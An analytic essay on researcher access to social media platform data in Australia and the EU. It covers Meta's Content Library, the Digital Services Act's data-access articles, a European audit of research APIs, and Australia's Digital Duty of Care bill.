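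Researchers who qualify then apply for a specific project, and their institution signs a legal agreement with Meta. The head of one large American laboratory told Mimizuka and colleagues that this took several weeks, perhaps a few months. To then use the API, researchers must install VPN software for a secure connection, prove their identity more than once and log in to the clean room, a virtual environment where they do the analysis.

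Researchers can retrieve up to 100,000 records at a time. As of 2025, they could download Facebook posts only from pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes and from profiles with at least 25,000 followers. Researchers in small European countries objected that these thresholds suited the United States. The objection is reasonable and would apply to many local pages in Australia, but CrowdTangle's threshold was no lower.

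The effect of the record limit depends on the study. In *What Else Are They Talking About?*, Angus, Harrington and colleagues (2024) examined 954 Facebook pages and groups that had shared links to fake news sites between 2016 and 2022. If each had posted once a day for seven years, the total would be about 2.4 million posts. Collecting them would take 25 retrievals at the library's maximum, which is tedious but possible. The limit would be a bigger problem for a study tracking a fast-moving rumour across all of Facebook.

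Mimizuka and colleagues also surveyed researchers about access and received 180 responses. Nineteen respondents had applied to the Content Library. Meta had accepted six, refused one and not yet decided on the other twelve, which is better evidence of delay than of refusal. Another twelve respondents had not applied because they found the process problematic. These numbers are small and come from the library's early period, when some respondents could still use CrowdTangle. Meta has since dropped a requirement for approval by an ethics board.

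In later interviews, one European researcher called the library's API "barely usable", and an American said the limits made it virtually useless for his kind of work. Others have used the library. *Facebook and the News Media*, an Australian study, drew on 15 years of news data from it and traced false claims about pencil voting, flood victims and hydroxychloroquine. Bruns thought in 2024 that scholars who were given access would probably find data similar to CrowdTangle's. He saw the main loss as the narrower range of people allowed access.

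Angus is harsher in his 2026 article, which Pearls and Irritations also published. He calls the library cumbersome and clean rooms "an inadequate solution for genuine platform observation". The interviews support him on the library, but he doesn't address Meta's privacy argument for clean rooms. Facebook cut back its older API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of millions of users. Comments also come largely from private individuals, so there is more reason to control a collection that includes them than there was with CrowdTangle.

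Privacy is a weaker reason for making the records hard to check. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that Meta gives Instagram posts and accounts new identifiers inside the library, and that researchers can't search there by a post's web address or an account's username. To check whether the library includes an Instagram post donated by a volunteer, a researcher must upload the account's address, hope that Meta's system recognises it, and then look through that account's posts for the donated one.

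## The case for a legal right to data

Meta could set the terms of its Content Library in Australia because no Australian law required it to give researchers anything. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Angus and his colleagues have repeatedly urged Australia to follow the EU's example.

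### Three routes to data in Europe

Article 39 requires these platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of the ads they show in the EU, for as long as each ad runs and for a year afterwards. The running-shoe ad that disappears from Meta's Australian library when its campaign ends would stay visible for another year in the EU. Each entry must name the advertiser, and whoever paid if that was someone else. It must also give the number of people reached and the main targeting criteria, including any used to exclude people. The law doesn't require platforms to publish what the ad cost.

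Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. Platforms must give researchers access without undue delay if the research concerns "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections, fundamental rights and children's wellbeing. Academics and researchers at non-profit groups qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They apply to the platform they want to study, which makes the first decision.

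Article 40(4) covers the company's internal records. Boutopoulou describes it as a statutory mechanism for "vetted researchers", who must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. A regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base (Ireland for Meta, TikTok and X) decides whether they qualify. If the regulator approves them, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to object, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

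Researchers could in principle use this third route to establish whether a betting company or Meta's own system had steered betting ads to young men. But it opened to applicants only in October 2025, and researchers can't use it to study an Australian election, because the research must concern risks in the EU.

### What Angus and his colleagues have asked for

Australia's draft misinformation law of 2023 would have let the media regulator demand information from platforms. In their submission on the draft, Bruns and colleagues, including Angus, recommended also requiring platforms to share data with academics, civil society or governments. They did not say who would approve requests or what a platform could refuse.

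The following year, Angus made his own call for a law like Europe's and also joined 20 other QUT researchers in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into social media. According to QUT (2024), they wanted access provisions "similar to those created in Europe" for independent, public-interest research.

The 2025 submission on climate and energy misinformation, which Angus led, called the DSA "not without flaws" but a critical step. It made five formal recommendations:

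- national laws on truth in political advertising
- real-time disclosure of who funds third-party campaigners
- the same pre-election advertising blackout online as on television and radio
- accurate labels for advertisers on platforms
- sustained public funding for independent monitoring, for example through the Australian Internet Observatory, with platforms contributing to the cost

Compelled access for researchers is not among the five, although Angus and colleagues mention the lack of "mandated data-sharing frameworks" elsewhere. A month later, the ADM+S Centre reported that the submission called for mandated access "modelled after but extending" the DSA. Angus may have made that demand when he testified. The centre didn't explain in its report what the extension would be.

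In a July 2026 article, Weatherall, Angus and Carah asked for three protections in Australia's planned digital duty of care. The first would stop platforms retaliating against researchers who do legitimate public-interest work, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran a plug-in for donating ads. The second would require platforms to provide data that researchers can export and publish from without restriction, which a clean room does not allow. The third would strengthen Australians' rights to download their own platform data and donate it to research.

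### What the European duties have delivered

A January 2026 audit tested whether the duty to share public data gives researchers what users can see. The auditors ran two sock puppets (accounts with invented owners) during two election periods and recorded the posts in their feeds. They then looked for the same posts in TikTok's research API and the Meta Content Library. The tools omitted up to about 50 per cent of the content and removed up to about 83 per cent of the metadata, the descriptive details attached to each post.

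Both figures are worst cases, and two accounts cannot show what share of all posts is missing. Some gaps may also protect people with small followings. But gaps of that size would ruin most estimates. Suppose half of all posts about an election are missing, and a researcher finds that 4 per cent of the retrievable ones are false. If the researcher knows nothing about the missing half, the true share of false posts could be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent.

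The European Commission has enforced the duties slowly. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly for an inadequate ad archive and for obstructing researchers. X agreed to correct its data access only in July 2026. In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome and left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A company can reply to such findings or offer changes before any final decision. TikTok offered changes in a separate case about its ad archive, and these became legally binding in December 2025.

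When X ended free academic access, Australian researchers could complain only to their own government, which had no law to enforce. European researchers had a regulator that could fine the company, although the benefit came two years late for anyone who had planned to study the 2024 European elections. After X's concession, Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* seems too bleak when it describes the European access framework as "only sustained by the hope" that it may one day recover.

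These results weaken Angus's 2024 argument that a law like Europe's was the way to get crucial data, but they support his 2026 argument for independent measurement alongside the law. The auditors could find the missing posts only because they had recorded the feeds themselves. The law also mattered, because it made those gaps possible evidence of a breach rather than just defects in a free product. The audit did not cover the newer route to internal records, where outsiders cannot independently record most of the data.

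### Privacy, trade secrets and who pays

Platforms often object that wider access would endanger users' privacy and reveal business secrets. Angus called these concerns "possibly valid" in 2024 but said companies often "cynically deployed" them. He gave no example, and his response does not fully address the privacy concern.

The 2023 submission offered a partial answer to privacy concerns. It supported limits on access to private messages and proposed that national research ethics rules cover any shared data. These protections are reasonable for public posts but less adequate for records of individual feeds, which Angus most wants to study. A month of someone's feed could reveal a pregnancy or a gambling problem even if it included no private messages, and removing the person's name might not hide their identity.

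Donated data largely avoid this problem because the volunteers have agreed to share them. A company's records also cover people who never agreed, which is a good reason to keep such records in a secure environment. Angus wants such environments too, but the July 2026 article calls for data that researchers can export. The two proposals are compatible if researchers can export ads and public posts, but only statistics from individual viewing records. The article doesn't make this distinction, but a law would need to.

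Trade secrets justify fewer refusals. Disclosing how many teenagers saw a dieting video would reveal little about how TikTok ranks videos, but disclosing the exact weights in its ranking formula could help competitors and spammers. The DSA sensibly requires a company that objects to propose an alternative, and lets a regulator judge the objection.

A separate concern is that platform funding could compromise the independence of research. The 2025 submission calls for large platforms to pay part of the cost of monitoring them and says that this must not affect "the independence of findings", but it proposes no safeguard. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on the harms of their products for decades, and predicts much the same from technology companies. The danger is greatest when a company chooses the project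 or can stop paying after an unwelcome result. A compulsory levy distributed by a public body would remove most of companies' power over the research.

Europe has a partial precedent, because the Commission charges the largest platforms an annual fee for supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong procedure to set how it is calculated. Companies can still contest a levy, but they can't cancel it over a study they dislike.

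Public funding has its own risks, since the parties that decide the budget also buy the political ads that the Observatory collects. Angus also has an interest, because his submission asks the government to fund infrastructure that his research centre helped to establish, though it discloses the connection. Having several funders would reduce the dependence on any one of them. The 2025 election study already drew on more than one source, as the McKinnon Foundation paid to recruit participants and the publicly funded Australian Internet Observatory developed the app.

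### From inquiry to legislation in Australia

The Australian government abandoned its misinformation bill in November 2024 because it could not find enough votes in the Senate. That left the QUT researchers' 2023 data-sharing proposal without a bill through which it could become law.

In March 2026, the Senate committee that had heard Angus's evidence on climate and energy published its report. The Social Science Research Council's *The Integrity Gap* reproduces the recommendations, three of which bear on his requests. In Recommendation 7, the committee asks the government to "explore funding models" for independent monitoring, and gives the Australian Internet Observatory as an example. In Recommendation 12, it asks for platforms to give the media regulator better data, including "denominator data", the totals needed to tell whether two million removed scam posts were most of the problem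 or a small part of it. In Recommendation 13, it asks the government to consider how to give researchers "adequate legal protection".

None of the three would oblige a platform to give a researcher any data. The Parliament of Australia chapter *Trust, resilience and transparency* also describes the proposal that platforms share the cost of monitoring, but the committee did not recommend it. ADM+S's *Critical research shapes national response to climate and energy misinformation* (2026) therefore overstates the result in saying that the report recognises the Observatory as "a necessary national capability". It also attributes the report to the government, although a Senate committee wrote it. Angus was more careful, saying that governments were catching up "only if they are willing to invest".

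The Australian Government went further in September 2026, when it released a draft of its digital duty of care bill. The draft provides that rules "may" require platforms to give researchers data, and leaves the kinds of data, the procedure and the review of decisions to those rules. This is weaker than the summary by Lander & Rogers, a law firm, which said the draft would "establish data access arrangements for approved researchers". Britain gave its ministers a similar optional power in 2025, and Boutopoulou was still arguing in September 2026 that researchers there needed better access.

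Only employees of Australian universities could become approved researchers. That would exclude journalists and non-profit groups, whom the 2023 submission proposed including, and probably many doctoral students, who usually receive scholarships rather than salaries. A university ethics committee would have to approve each project, much as the 2023 submission proposed. Angus wants platforms to help pay for research, but rules made under the draft could allow them to charge researchers the reasonable cost of access.

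The subject of the research could be a bigger obstacle. It must relate to matters the online safety law covers, and UTS (2026) saw little to suggest that the new duty would extend in practice to democracy or electoral integrity. A study of self-harm videos would presumably qualify, but the Observatory's study of election ads, on which Angus based much of his evidence to the Senate, might not. The DSA, by contrast, expressly includes risks to elections.

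The draft goes further than the DSA in one respect, because it would let approved researchers use sock puppets despite any other Australian law or any contract, and protect them from civil claims if they acted in good faith. A researcher could pose as a 14-year-old girl on Instagram and record what the system recommended, despite Meta's ban on false identities. Angus complained in 2024 that audits and scraping were "fraught with legal risk". The draft would remove much of that risk in Australian courts, but it could not stop a company suing in California.

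The draft's part on research falls short of the three protections in the July article. Its immunity covers sock puppets but not plug-ins that collect donated ads, and it doesn't forbid platforms to close researchers' accounts. It also doesn't guarantee that researchers can export data or publish freely, or give users a right to donate their own data. Other parts of the draft come closer to Angus's wider demands. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, could demand documents from platforms and make them report against standards chosen by the Commissioner. That would address Angus's objection to companies deciding how to measure their own risks.

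The research provisions remained in the bill until at least November. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists both data access schemes and sock puppet identities among the bill's main provisions. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November after a deal between the government and the Greens, according to So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026). The final version requires platforms to let users turn algorithms off, which Angus, Burgess and Third had called the wrong fix.

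So reports that penalties rise to 5 per cent of global revenue but doesn't mention researcher access. If the increase doesn't cover the data access rules, the maximum penalty for breaking them may still be the 6,000 penalty units set in the September draft. For a company, that is about A$10 million, which Meta could easily afford. And if Parliament kept the draft's wording, nobody can become an approved researcher until the government makes rules for approving them, so until then researchers can't rely even on the permission to use sock puppets.
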